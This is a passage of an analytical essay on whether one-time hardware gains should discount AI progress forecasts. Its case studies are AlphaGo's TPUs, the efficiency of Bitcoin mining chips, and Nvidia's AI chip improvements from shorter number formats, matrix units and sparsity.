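The 2016 paper does not name the GPU model. If each GPU was about as fast as a K80 chip, and a TPU was 25 times as fast, then 48 TPUs were as fast as about 1,220 GPUs. That is seven times the 176 GPUs of AlphaGo Fan, or 2.8 doublings. If DeepMind used GPUs faster than the K80, the increase was smaller.

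The value of a doubling depends on which rows of the table one uses. Going from four to eight GPUs added 40 points with the same number of CPUs, which resembles adding a chip that speeds up only the neural networks. At that rate, the TPUs would have added about 110 points. The average from eight to 280 GPUs is 54 points per doubling, which gives about 150. Among the machines with 64 or more GPUs, the gain was 108 points per doubling, which gives about 305, but the number of CPUs also grew, so this figure is probably too high. All three estimates extrapolate well beyond 280 GPUs, where the returns may have been lower. The version with 280 GPUs won only 53% of its games against the one with 176 (confidence interval 39% to 67%), so these games alone cannot show that it was stronger.

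On these estimates, the chip accounts for between a fifth and a half of the 595 points. Its share would be larger if it also got credit for the larger networks, which take longer to evaluate, but Silver's tests suggest that DeepMind could have used a larger policy network without TPUs. A network with 256 filters per layer instead of 192 took about 50% longer to evaluate a position, yet AlphaGo won 55% of its games with it, a gain of about 35 points.

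A small contribution can still decide a match. *Quantifying the performance of the TPU, our first machine learning chip* (Jouppi, 2017) called TPUs "instrumental" in the victory over Lee Sedol. If Lee's rating was about 3,500, AlphaGo Lee's rating of 3,739 gave it an 80% chance of winning each game, which matches the final score of 4–1. Without the 110 to 305 points that the chip added, the chance would have been between 41% and 68%. These percentages are only indicative, because the match allowed far more time than five seconds per move. A famous victory can make underlying progress look greater than it was, because the result changes abruptly when a program overtakes its opponent, even if the program has improved only a little.

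### Brundage's adjustment for hardware

On 8 March 2016, the day before the match and two months before Google revealed the TPU, the researcher Miles Brundage tried to separate AlphaGo's progress from the effect of its hardware. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, he observed that the largest version of AlphaGo used much more computing power than any earlier Go program he knew of. He wrote that on a single GPU, AlphaGo would have rated only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen, the strongest commercial programs. He concluded that AlphaGo probably represented some progress on equal hardware, but much less than a comparison with its largest version implied.

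Brundage also adjusted for effort and data. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, while the rival program at Facebook had one or two, and DeepMind trained AlphaGo on a large collection of human games. He also noted that a 2011 extrapolation by Hiroshi Yamashita had put superhuman Go four years away, so the result was less sudden than many experts thought. Overall, he advised readers to be slightly less impressed by AlphaGo.

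His comparison on one GPU somewhat understates how much the algorithms contributed. Crazy Stone was rated 1,929 in Silver's tournament, so AlphaGo with one GPU was 252 points ahead, enough to win four games out of five. With two GPUs it was 809 points ahead. On a machine with 48 CPUs and eight GPUs, the full program scored 2,890, while a version with neither of its neural networks scored 1,457. But the networks needed GPUs to run quickly enough, so it is impossible to divide the credit strictly between algorithms and hardware.

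Brundage adjusts for the amount of hardware, which mattered at least as much as the type. Going from eight GPUs to 176 added 250 points, and going from one to 176 added 959. Switching to TPUs added perhaps 110 to 305. A forecaster looking for temporary causes of AlphaGo's progress should therefore have considered DeepMind's willingness to use hundreds of processors before considering a secret chip.

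His choice of starting point also affects the chip's share of the year's progress. From Crazy Stone to AlphaGo Lee, the best rating rose by 1,810 points. AlphaGo Fan, which ran on GPUs, accounted for two thirds of this. The TPU's 110 to 305 points are between 6% and 17% of the total, and its ceiling of 595 points is 33%. Go programs at Facebook and elsewhere had also improved in the months before the match, so starting from those would make the total rise somewhat smaller and the chip's share slightly larger.

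### Hardware in training

These estimates cover only the hardware AlphaGo used while playing, not the hardware used to train it. Silver reported that training all of AlphaGo Fan's networks took about a month on 50 GPUs. The first TPU could not have replaced those GPUs for training.

But a program that learns from its own games has to play those games first, and playing them is inference. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, taking about 0.4 seconds per move to examine 1,600 continuations. At 200 moves per game, playing them one at a time would have taken more than 12 years, so DeepMind ran many at once. Adjusting the network took only 64 GPUs. The practice made the network itself stronger. Even when AlphaGo Zero chose its moves without any search, it was rated 3,055, nearly as high as AlphaGo Fan with its 176 GPUs.

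The next program, AlphaZero, which also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi, divided its hardware even more unevenly. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports using 5,000 first-generation TPUs to generate games and 64 second-generation TPUs, which could also handle training, to adjust the networks. In Go, AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo Lee after eight hours. If the TPU's 25-fold lead held for this work, the same number of K80 chips would have needed more than eight days. Researchers who can repeat an experiment overnight instead of waiting more than a week will try more ideas, which is the kind of indirect benefit Babcock had in mind.

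Better algorithms also reduced the compute needed for training. OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency* estimates that AlphaZero needed an eighth as much compute as AlphaGo Zero to reach the same level. That gain is about as large as the sevenfold increase from replacing AlphaGo Fan's GPUs with AlphaGo Lee's TPUs.

DeepMind may have used TPUs to generate the training games for AlphaGo Lee's value network. Those games required a search at every move, so TPUs would have helped, but the published papers do not list the chips used. If DeepMind did use TPUs, they account for part of the remaining 290 to 485 points of progress up to March 2016, and their true share is closer to the ceiling.

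### The size of the correction

In the simple model, if forecasters find that a share s of recent progress came from a one-time gain, they have to divide their expected wait by 1 − s. The table applies this rule to the recent-progress forecaster from the earlier example, who originally expected a 3.5-year wait.

| Evidence for the chip's share of progress | Share | Corrected wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rise from Crazy Stone to AlphaGo Lee, chip's estimated effect in play | 6–17% | 3.7–4.2 years |
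| Same rise, all 595 points credited to the chip | 33% | 5.2 years |
| Rise from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Lee only | 19–51% | 4.3–7.2 years |
| Earlier worked example | 88% | 28 years |

Babcock was right about the direction, but a correction based on AlphaGo should have been modest. Someone who extrapolated from the whole year should have lengthened their expected wait for human-level AI by 6% to 20%, and by about half at most. Someone who looked only at the five months between the two matches should have lengthened it more, up to roughly doubling it. A forecaster who measured progress by the compute used for training had almost nothing to correct, because training still ran on GPUs.

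Later versions of AlphaGo provide a test of whether subtracting the chip's share of the gain improves a forecast. AlphaGo's rating rose by about 120 points a month from October 2015 to March 2016. It then rose by about 110 points a month until Master's games in January 2017, even though there was no comparable change of chip and Master played on far fewer TPUs. Extending the earlier pace would have given a forecast of about 4,930 for January 2017, close to the actual 4,858. Removing the chip's estimated share first would have given a forecast between 4,320 and 4,710. Two periods in the history of one program are weak evidence, and TPUs may have contributed to Master's training. But subtracting a one-time gain improves a forecast only if the other causes of progress continue at their old pace, and in this case better algorithms compensated for the lack of another jump in hardware.

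## Bitcoin mining chips: what follows once specialisation is complete

Better algorithms kept improving AlphaGo after it changed chips, but they have barely helped Bitcoin miners, because the mining calculation has not changed since 2009. Mining machines therefore show how hardware develops once a task runs entirely on dedicated chips.

Bitcoin is a digital currency whose users share one record of all payments. Miners compete to add each new block of payments to the record, and the winner receives new bitcoins. To win, a miner must find a number that, when combined with a summary of the block and run twice through a scrambling function called SHA-256, gives a result below a certain threshold. Miners mainly try one number after another, and each try is called a hash. The software adjusts the threshold every 2,016 blocks so that a block takes about ten minutes on average, however fast the machines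 become.

### From CPUs to dedicated chips

Miners started on CPUs in January 2009. According to Taylor (2017), GPU mining software appeared in September and October 2010, the first open-source FPGA design in June 2011, and the first dedicated chip, an ASIC, in January 2013.

SHA-256 scrambles its input in 64 rounds, and each round needs the result of the one before, so a chip cannot compute the rounds of a single try in parallel. But different tries are independent, and a GPU can run many at once. On an FPGA, designers gave each round its own circuit and connected the circuits in sequence, so that one try entered and another finished every clock cycle. The first ASICs loosely followed this layout. Three companies were racing to sell them and put getting a chip working ahead of making it good. Butterfly Labs, one of the three, found that its chip used four to eight times as much power as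 it had expected.

The table gives the energy efficiency of typical machines at each stage.

| Machine | Date | Million hashes per joule |
|---|---|---|
| CPU (Intel Core i7-990X) | CPU mining from January 2009 | 0.25 |
| GPU (AMD 7970) | GPU mining from September 2010 | 3.4 |
| Board with four FPGAs | FPGA mining from June 2011 | 22 |
| First ASICs | January 2013 | 167 |
| Antminer S9 | 2016 | 10,200 |
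| Antminer S21 XP Hydro | best on sale in early 2025 | 83,000 |
| Antminer S23 Hydro | announced May 2025 | 105,000 |
| SEALMINER A4 | April 2026 | 106,000 |

The first five rows are calculated from Taylor's figures for speed and power, except that the CPU is assumed to use 130 watts. The S21 figure comes from Fidelity's *How Bitdeer Is Transforming Bitcoin Mining Machines*, and the S23 figure comes from the manual quoted in ViaBTC's *Best Bitcoin Miners in 2026*. The figure in the last row comes from the manufacturer, Bitdeer (2026).

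Sources disagree about how much energy the first ASICs used. Taylor and Fidelity both give about 6 joules per billion hashes, the figure used here, whereas TheEnergyMag's *The Hidden Message of Bitmain’s S23 Rollout* (2025) gives 1.2. The higher figure is more likely, because *The Unreasonable Fundamental Incertitudes Behind Bitcoin Mining* (2013) lists a Butterfly Labs chip on sale that July at a reported 3.2 joules per billion hashes.

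Moving from FPGAs to ASICs improved performance per dollar much more than performance per joule. Gizmodo's *Digital Drills* describes an FPGA machine that cost $2,000 in January 2013 and had a sixtieth of the computing power of a cheaper ASIC machine released a month later. The first ASICs did only about eight times as much computation per joule as FPGAs.

### Growth before, during and after the jump

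The best available baseline for the years before the jump is the general trend in the energy efficiency of computers.

| Period | Gain in hashes per joule | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|
| General trend for computers since 2000 | twofold every 2.5 years | 0.12 |
| January 2009 to January 2013 | 660-fold | 0.70 |
| January 2013 to mid-2016 | 61-fold | 0.51 |
| Mid-2016 to April 2026 | 10-fold | 0.10 |

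Miners changed the type of chip three times in the first four years, ending with ASICs, the most specialised type. Efficiency continued to rise quickly after that because the first ASICs used old manufacturing technology. Manufacturers name each generation of transistors by a length in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. The first mining ASICs were at 130 nm, and by mid-2015 designers had reached 16 nm, the most advanced generation then available. Speed mattered because miners share the rewards in proportion to their hashing, so each machine earns less as others join. Taylor calculates that, at the average growth of mining up to 2017, a machine earned more than half of its lifetime bitcoins in its first three months.

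Once mining chips had caught up with the rest of the industry, their efficiency improved at roughly the general rate. The newest machines use liquid cooling, which the S9 did not have, so comparing them with the S9 may slightly overstate the rate. The best air-cooled machine in ViaBTC's comparison needs 13.5 joules per trillion hashes, which makes it 7.3 times as efficient as the S9, an improvement of about 0.09 orders of magnitude a year.

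These figures let us test Babcock's advice over a longer period than AlphaGo's. In January 2013, a forecaster who extended the pace of the previous four years would have expected efficiency to rise by 9.3 orders of magnitude by April 2026. One who treated the changes of chip as one-time gains and returned to the general trend would have expected 1.6. The actual rise was 2.8. Discounting the jump gave a far better forecast, but it was still too low by a factor of 16 because the new chips had yet to catch up in manufacturing. They had caught up by mid-2016, and from then on efficiency rose by 1.0 orders of magnitude, compared with the 1.2 implied by the general trend and the 5.0 implied by the recent pace.

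Better efficiency also explains only part of the growth in total mining. By July 2017, miners were calculating 850 billion times as many hashes per second as at the start, an increase of 11.9 orders of magnitude. Even if every miner had used an S9, better efficiency would account for only 4.6 of those orders of magnitude. The rest came from people running more machines and paying for more electricity, which a rising bitcoin price made worthwhile.

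### Better transistors or better design

To find out how much specialised chips owe to their design, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, first modelled what a chip's physical properties allow, whatever it calculates. From the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs, they estimated how many transistors fit on a chip of a given size and manufacturing generation, and how many of these can be active within a given power limit. Together with the clock speed, this gives the chip's physical potential. For any two chips, they then calculated

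gain from design = total gain / gain in physical potential.

This ratio is called the chip specialisation return. A value of 1 means the newer chip makes no better use of its transistors than the older one.

Mining ASICs from 2016 computed 510 times as many hashes per second per square millimetre of chip as the first ones. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, and better design for the remaining factor of 1.7. The earlier move from a CPU to the first ASIC had raised the same measure about a thousandfold, and Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that most of the gain from design came with such changes of chip type. They call this a "non-recurring boost". Among later improvements, they single out ASICBoost, which shares work between tries and gave a one-time gain of 20%.

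They applied the method to three other tasks.

| Task | Total gain in speed | Gain from design |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining on ASICs | 510-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Video decoding on ASICs | up to 64-fold | below 1 for the fastest chips |
| Computer games on GPUs | 13- to 16-fold | 1.0- to 1.6-fold |
| Image-recognition networks on FPGAs | 24-fold (AlexNet), 9-fold (VGG-16) | up to 6-fold |

Good engineering can still produce a value below 1. The fastest video decoder had about 36 times as many transistors as the oldest, and using them all well is difficult. Fuchs and Wentzlaff point out that even keeping the ratio constant requires new designs and programming methods, so the gains they credit to transistors still depended on designers.

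Design contributed most to neural networks, the newest of the four tasks, where researchers were still finding ways to reduce the computation required. One group, for example, used a mathematical transformation that needs fewer multiplications for the small filters in AlexNet. But the data covered only about four years, and the fastest designs were ahead because they used more of the chip rather than using it more efficiently.

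Fuchs and Wentzlaff also estimated how good each kind of chip could become once transistors stopped shrinking, which the industry then expected to happen at 5 nm. For mining, they projected a limit of 24 to 82 billion hashes per joule, depending on how they extended the curve. Machines on sale in 2026 reach about 105 billion. Manufacturers have since moved beyond 5 nm, which probably explains part of the difference. Liquid cooling may explain some of the rest, since the best air-cooled machine in ViaBTC's comparison reaches 74 billion. The projection was too pessimistic, but gains still seem to come mainly from better transistors rather than better chip design. Fidelity's article attributes the biggest efficiency gains of the past decade to the chip manufacturer TSMC and describes changes in chip design as incremental.

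### Whether jumps change later growth

Mining chips returned to roughly the old growth rate, but other technologies have often grown faster after a jump. The largest collection of cases is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020. It measures each jump by how many years early the progress came. For example, if a technology had been gaining two units a year and a new invention took it from 600 units to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, which is a jump of 95 years. The investigation counts jumps of at least ten years and classes those of 100 years or more as large.

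A study of 38 trends in about 21 areas found 88 jumps, 39 of them large. Many occurred in trends so irregular that a jump meant little. Only 14 jumps were both large and clearly outside the earlier trend. Ten events caused those 14, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported that the growth rate changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends. Of the 20 trends that contained a jump, 14 had a sharp change in growth rate at the time of a jump. For example, the record temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the record by as much as 140 years of progress at that rate, and it then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Progress can also stall after a jump. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in the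 1850s, was so far ahead of its time that by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

Grace called the link a quick observation that needed checking, and part of it may come from the method. If growth becomes ten times as fast and the next record comes two years later, that record represents 20 years of progress at the old rate. The method counts this as an 18-year jump, even if progress was steady at the new rate. AI Impacts also chose technologies that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a later follow-up, estimates that about 4 in 50 technologies would show a large, clear jump, compared with 12 of AI Impacts' 38 trends.

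Most specialised chips would not have qualified for the count. At the general rate of 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, the step from FPGAs to the first mining ASICs equalled about seven years of progress. It took a year and a half, so the jump was less than six years. Google's estimate of seven years for the TPU is also below the threshold. Only the whole series of changes from CPU to ASIC, at about 19 years, would qualify.

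The cause of a jump in performance is a better guide to later growth than its size. Aeroplanes were already improving faster than ships when they first became able to cross the Atlantic, in 1919. The record for crossing speed jumped, and from then on it could rise at the faster pace of aircraft. A mining ASIC, by contrast, is made of the same transistors as a CPU, so once its design is close to its best, it improves only as fast as transistors do. The jump from a new specialised chip is therefore, on its own, little reason to expect faster growth in hardware afterwards.

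### Where AI differs from mining

Mining leaves chip designers unusually little to improve. A blog post from SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, uses the term "computational confinement" for this problem, in which a fixed, simple task offers few further savings after the first reasonable design. AI developers can change the task by adopting a new kind of network or numbers with fewer bits, and engineers can design the next chip to suit. Designers of AI chips can also look for savings in moving data, which matters little in mining because the calculation needs hardly any memory.

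However, redesigning a chip for new models sometimes only restores an advantage it had lost, which adds nothing to growth. Suppose a chip is ten times as efficient as a GPU on this year's models but only four times as efficient on next year's, which use an operation it handles badly. A redesigned chip that restores the tenfold advantage is 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor on the new models, but the advantage over the GPU is no larger than before. The advantage grows only if the new models suit specialised hardware better than the old ones did, for instance because they can use lower-precision numbers.

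Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected design gains to level off for neural networks too as the field matured. If AI developers settled on one kind of model for many years, their chips would come to resemble mining chips and improve at about the pace of transistors. For mining chips, that has meant a doubling roughly every three years since 2016.

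## Nvidia's AI chips: one-time gains that kept coming

Improvement in mining chips slowed to the pace of transistor improvement within three and a half years of the first dedicated designs, but Nvidia's AI chips kept improving faster than that. Their peak speed rose about a thousandfold between 2012 and 2022, mostly through changes that engineers can make only once, such as replacing 32-bit numbers with 16-bit ones. If such one-time gains keep coming for a decade, a forecaster who subtracts them from the trend will repeatedly underestimate the next chip.

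### A thousandfold in ten years

The magazine IEEE Spectrum named this pace Huang's law after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, gave the figures in a conference talk, *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023). He added the B200 to them in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024).

| Chip | Year | Trillion operations per second | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
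| K20X | 2012 | 3.9 | (32-bit numbers) |
| M40 | 2015 | 6.8 | (32-bit numbers) |
| P100 | 2016 | 21 | 16-bit numbers |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | matrix units |
| Quadro RTX 8000 | 2018 | 261 | matrix units for 8-bit numbers |
| A100 | 2020 | 1,248 | skipping of zeros |
| H100 | 2022 | 4,000 | 8-bit numbers with a fractional part |
| B200 | 2024 | 20,000 | 4-bit numbers, two pieces of silicon |

These are peak inference speeds, each in a short number format that suits the chip. An operation in the last row is therefore much simpler than one in the first. Dally also divided the total gain among its causes.

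| Cause | Factor up to the H100 | Factor up to the B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Instructions that do more at once, including matrix units | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5 | 3 |
| Skipping of zeros | 2 | 2 |
| Larger chip | – | 2 |
| Product of the factors | 1,000 | 4,800 |
| Ratio of the speeds in the first table | 1,015 | 5,076 |

The factors multiply to the right totals. On this account, better transistors contributed 0.4 of the three orders of magnitude gained up to the H100, and changes that can't be repeated contributed the other 2.6.

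How much each cause contributed is less certain than the total gain. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, compares the H100's speed in different number formats. With 8-bit numbers in its matrix units, the chip is about 30 times as fast as with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Skipping zeros doubles this to 60, whereas Dally's factors for the same three changes multiply to 400. The remaining 17-fold gain is the rise in plain 32-bit speed from the K20X to the H100, which does not depend on short formats, matrix units or skipping zeros. Dally's factor of 2.5 for manufacturing is too small to explain it. Higher power consumption may explain part of the difference. Dally's figures for 2024 give a 5,000-fold gain in speed but only a 1,250-fold gain in efficiency, so one chip now draws four times as much power. If the split based on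 the H100 is closer to the truth, unrepeatable changes contributed 1.8 of the three orders of magnitude instead of 2.6, which is still more than half.

### Shorter numbers

A multiplier circuit combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so its size grows roughly with the square of the numbers' length. Halving the length therefore shrinks the multiplier to about a quarter of its size, but the wires and memory that deliver the numbers shrink only by half. In practice, halving the length roughly doubles a chip's speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The H100's matrix units, for example, perform 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,980 trillion at 8 bits.

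Shorter number formats are less accurate. Four bits can represent only 16 values. If these are evenly spaced whole numbers, 1.5 has to be rounded to 1 or 2, an error of a third. Dally proposes spacing the values by equal ratios instead, as on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the largest error to 9%. This also simplifies multiplication, because multiplying two numbers means adding their logarithms. Another of his group's methods gives each group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale factor, so that the available values cover only the range of those numbers.

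Such methods explain why the gains from shorter numbers came in several steps. Researchers had to find that networks still worked with fewer bits before it was worthwhile for Nvidia to build circuits for the new format. Epoch AI describes a cycle in which software developers get a small benefit from a new format on existing chips, then a large one on the next chips.

### Matrix units and zeros

Before a processor calculates anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. Dally estimates that this takes a GPU about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per instruction, whatever the instruction does. A single 16-bit multiplication and addition takes 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead uses about 20 times as much energy as the calculation.

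Nvidia reduced the overhead by making each instruction do more work. The P100 generation could multiply four pairs of numbers and add up the results in one step, which cut the overhead to five times the useful work. The V100's matrix units multiply small blocks of numbers, which cut it to 22% of the useful work, or 16% in the 8-bit version.

A matrix unit thus cuts the energy of a 16-bit operation about 17-fold. Later designs can save little more by cutting overhead, since removing all that remains would reduce the energy per 8-bit operation by only a seventh.

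Skipping zeros works differently because it requires changing the network. Many parameters of a trained network are close to zero and have little effect, so developers can set them to exactly zero and train the rest a little longer to compensate. A chip can't easily skip zeros in random places, so the A100 and H100 require a fixed pattern of two zeros in every group of four parameters and multiply only the other two.

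This doubles the peak speed, but only for networks that developers have prepared this way. Dally's factor of 2 compares two peak speeds and is not a measurement on real workloads. Epoch AI leaves out this factor and rates the H100 at 1,980 trillion operations per second, half of Dally's figure. Without the factor, the thousandfold gain since 2012 becomes about 500-fold.

### Links between chips

Dally's breakdown covers single chips, but a large model does not fit on one. By his figures, storing one copy of the parameters of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, takes 20 GPUs. The GPUs must constantly exchange intermediate results, and they sit idle when the links between them are too slow.

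The standard connection between processors in a computer, PCI Express, carried 32 gigabytes per second in 2011 and 128 in 2023. Nvidia's own link, NVLink, connects GPUs directly and carries 900 gigabytes per second for each H100, seven times as much. The B200 has twice that, and one cabinet connects 72 B200s so that every GPU can reach every other at full speed.

The switches in this network can also do arithmetic. In training, each GPU calculates its own corrections to the parameters, and every GPU needs the sum. If the switch adds up the corrections as they pass through, each GPU sends its data once and receives only the total. Dally says this doubles the network's effective capacity, from 130 to 260 terabytes per second for the cabinet of 72 GPUs.

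Faster links raise the share of peak speed that users obtain, not the peak speed itself. Epoch AI puts this share at 20% to 70% for training. Memory also limits it. The speed at which AI chips read their memory has doubled only about every four years, compared with every 2.3 years for 32-bit calculation, so over a decade calculation has become 20 times as fast and memory less than six times. Programs that spend most of their time waiting for data therefore get only part of the thousandfold gain.

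Software has an effect of a similar size. In a standard set of training tests, Nvidia's best result with the H100 was 6.7 times as fast as its first result with the A100, two and a half years earlier. Over the same period, better software alone made existing A100s up to 2.5 times as fast.

### The rate with the number format held fixed

A thousandfold gain in ten years is 0.30 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every year. Measuring how fast chips improve at the same kind of calculation requires comparing them in the same number format. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, compared chips for Epoch AI using 16-bit numbers and found that performance grew 36% a year.

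| Measure | Number format | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, Nvidia's chips | shortest, zeros skipped | 0.30 | 1.0 years |
| Peak speed, AI chips | 16 bits | 0.13 | 2.3 years |
| Operations per joule, Nvidia's chips | shortest, zeros skipped | 0.26 | 1.2 years |
| Operations per joule, AI chips | 32 bits | 0.10 | 3.0 years |
| Operations per dollar, AI chips to 2023 | 32 bits | 0.14 | 2.1 years |
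| Operations per dollar, AI chips since 2023 | adjusted for length | 0.17 | 1.7 years |

The headline rate falls by more than half for speed and by about three fifths for energy efficiency. Even these lower rates may be too high. In an earlier summary, Epoch AI estimated that the raw number of operations per second grew only about 20% a year, or 0.08 orders of magnitude, with matrix units and shorter number formats adding the rest.

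The last row of the table is the newest estimate, which also appears on Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard. Epoch AI multiplied each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the number format. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score, so a shorter format doesn't raise the score by itself, although matrix units still do. Epoch AI then divided the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. The result grew by 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

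A longer comparison gives almost the same rate as the three-year one. After inflation, Nvidia's 2025 GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times its performance on this measure. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold in nine years, or 0.17 orders of magnitude a year.

Performance per dollar grew very unevenly over the three years. It rose 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers kept buying the H100, then roughly doubled each year as they moved to Blackwell, the B200's generation. A gap of four orders of magnitude would take about 160 years to close at the first rate, 13 years at the second, and 23 years at the three-year average.

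Prices also reflect profit margins. On the same measure, Google's v6e, a recent TPU, offers 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100. But Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas the H100's price includes Nvidia's profit. If competition reduced that profit, compute would become cheaper without any technical progress, which would be another one-time gain.

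The newest figures for energy efficiency are less consistent. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years, which matches the 40%. Epoch AI's later overview repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which corresponds to 29%. According to the same overview, the B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 did four years earlier, which is a doubling every two and a half years. All of these rates are about half of Dally's or a little more.

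### Would subtracting the gains have improved a forecast?

Extending the recent pace would have given a better forecast for Nvidia's chips, whereas for mining chips it was much better to treat the change of hardware as a one-time gain. From the K20X to the V100, speed rose 32-fold in five years, or 0.30 orders of magnitude a year. In 2024, the B200 reached 20,000 trillion operations per second. A forecaster in 2017 who extended the earlier pace would have expected about 16,000 by then. One who attributed that pace to shorter number formats and matrix units, and assumed a return to the rate for a fixed number format, would have expected about 1,100.

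That figure relies on 4-bit numbers, which few developers could use for training. At 8 bits the B200's peak is 10,000, still nine times the cautious forecast. Many models ran well on short numbers, so their developers got real gains.

The cautious forecaster was right that nobody could repeat the move to 16 bits or the first matrix unit, but wrong to assume that no other inefficiency remained. In 2017, a forecaster could have listed the next gains from products already in use, because Google had been using 8-bit numbers for two years and the V100's matrix units still worked at 16 bits. In 2013, a similar list for mining would have included little beyond replacing old manufacturing technology.

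Brian, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued in 2023 that improvements of this kind follow an S-curve and would stagnate within ten years if they had not already. He compared general-purpose software and hardware to a power station that uses its entire output to run a giant flashlight, which shines on solar panels that supply the public. Removing the flashlight brings an enormous gain, but engineers can do it only once. The comparison fits each individual change, but it does not show how many such changes are possible. Performance per dollar doubled after mid-2024, which suggests that at least one was still available in 2023.

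### How much room is left

Dally's data allow a rough estimate of how much more speed the same sources can provide. Engineers can halve the length of numbers only twice more, from 4 bits to 2 and then to 1, which would give a factor of four if each halving doubles the speed. Removing the last overhead of the matrix units would add a factor of 1.16. If chips could skip three of every four parameters instead of two, they would gain another factor of two. Together, these gains would multiply speed by 9.3, just under one order of magnitude. The same sources had already given the H100 a factor of 60, which the B200's 4-bit numbers raised to 120.

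The gain from shorter number formats is the most doubtful part of this estimate. A one-bit number can take only two values, and Epoch AI thinks formats have "little or no room to shrink further". Without this gain, the remaining factor is 2.3.

Dally expected about another tenfold gain in efficiency from skipping zeros, using better number formats and moving data with less energy. He works for Nvidia, which sells the chips, so his estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. His group has built a small test chip that performs 95.6 trillion operations per joule, about ten times the 9 trillion he gives for the H100. But the test chip uses 4-bit numbers where the H100 uses 8-bit ones, and it reaches this efficiency only at its lowest voltage. Its clock ranges from 152 to 1,760 million steps per second, and the lowest voltage presumably goes with the slowest clock. Matching the speed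 of the fastest clock would then take about 12 times as much silicon, so most of the saving in electricity would require more chips.

The ceiling had come up earlier, in a 2021 online debate about automated chip design. One side argued that the moves from CPUs to GPUs and from GPUs to TPUs raised the share of transistors that do useful work. Because this share cannot exceed 100%, such gains could not continue for as long as the doublings of Moore's law. On this view, chips were already less than a factor of ten from the limit.

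The other side expected custom chips to bring gains of 2- to 50-fold for existing tasks and 10- to 1,000-fold for novel ones. It cited past gains of 100- to 400-fold in moving from simple CPU programs to specialised chips. The 100- to 400-fold range came from multiplying the advantage of GPUs over CPUs by the advantage of TPUs over both, which counts part of the gain twice. In Google's tests, the first TPU was 29 times as fast as a CPU.

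The two sides were closer than they appear from these numbers. The optimist agreed that TPUs were probably within a factor of four of the best possible design for the work they already did. The factor of up to 1,000 applied to a new kind of network that no existing chip suited, for which the optimist hoped automated design could supply a dedicated chip within days instead of years. This would shorten the time new ideas spend running on unsuitable hardware, but it would not raise the best performance a chip could reach on any one task. A forecaster who starts from today's AI chips, running the networks they suit, should therefore not include the factor of up to 1,000.

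The argument from the 100% limit also has a weakness, because "useful work" has no fixed definition. The sceptic counted calculating unnecessary digits as waste, but which digits are unnecessary depends on what researchers have learned about neural networks. All the work of an 8-bit multiplier seemed useful until networks ran well on 4 bits. The limit is fixed only for a given network and level of accuracy.

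A third participant, who had worked in chip design, guessed that specialised hardware would be about twice as fast three years later, counting every source of improvement. On Epoch AI's measure, by mid-2024 the H100 offered 1.4 times the performance per dollar of the A100, the leading chip at the time of the debate. By the end of 2025 the GB300 offered 3.6 times the A100's performance per dollar. The guess was too high for the first three years, but chips passed the guessed level soon afterwards, as one would expect when growth comes in jumps.

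In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that hardware was about five orders of magnitude less efficient than the human brain, in both cost and energy. They expected it to improve by no more than about two orders of magnitude within 15 years, mostly through chip design. That upper limit works out to 0.13 orders a year, the same as Rahman's rate for 16-bit numbers, so it matches the trend for a fixed number format. Performance per dollar has since grown slightly faster, at 0.17 orders a year. At that rate, it would improve by 2.6 orders in 15 years, leaving about half of the original five orders.

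They are pessimistic because of the physics of transistors. Sanders had researched ways around one limit: at room temperature, a conventional transistor needs at least 60 millivolts more on its control terminal for every tenfold increase in current. A transistor that must carry 100,000 times as much current when on as when off therefore needs at least 300 millivolts. Dally's test chip ran at 460 millivolts. Because switching energy falls with the square of the voltage, lowering it to 300 would reduce that energy by a factor of 2.4 at most, and would make the clock even slower.

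Data movement is much further from its limits. Dally puts the energy for reading one 32-bit number at 640 picojoules from memory outside the chip, 50 from a large memory on the chip and 5 from a small memory next to the multiplier. Reading a number from memory on the chip instead of outside it can therefore take up to 128 times less energy. Engineers can get closer to that saving by stacking memory on top of the processor or by reusing each number more often, and they are far from exhausting either method. But only programs limited by memory would see most of the benefit.

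### When a run of one-time gains is a trend

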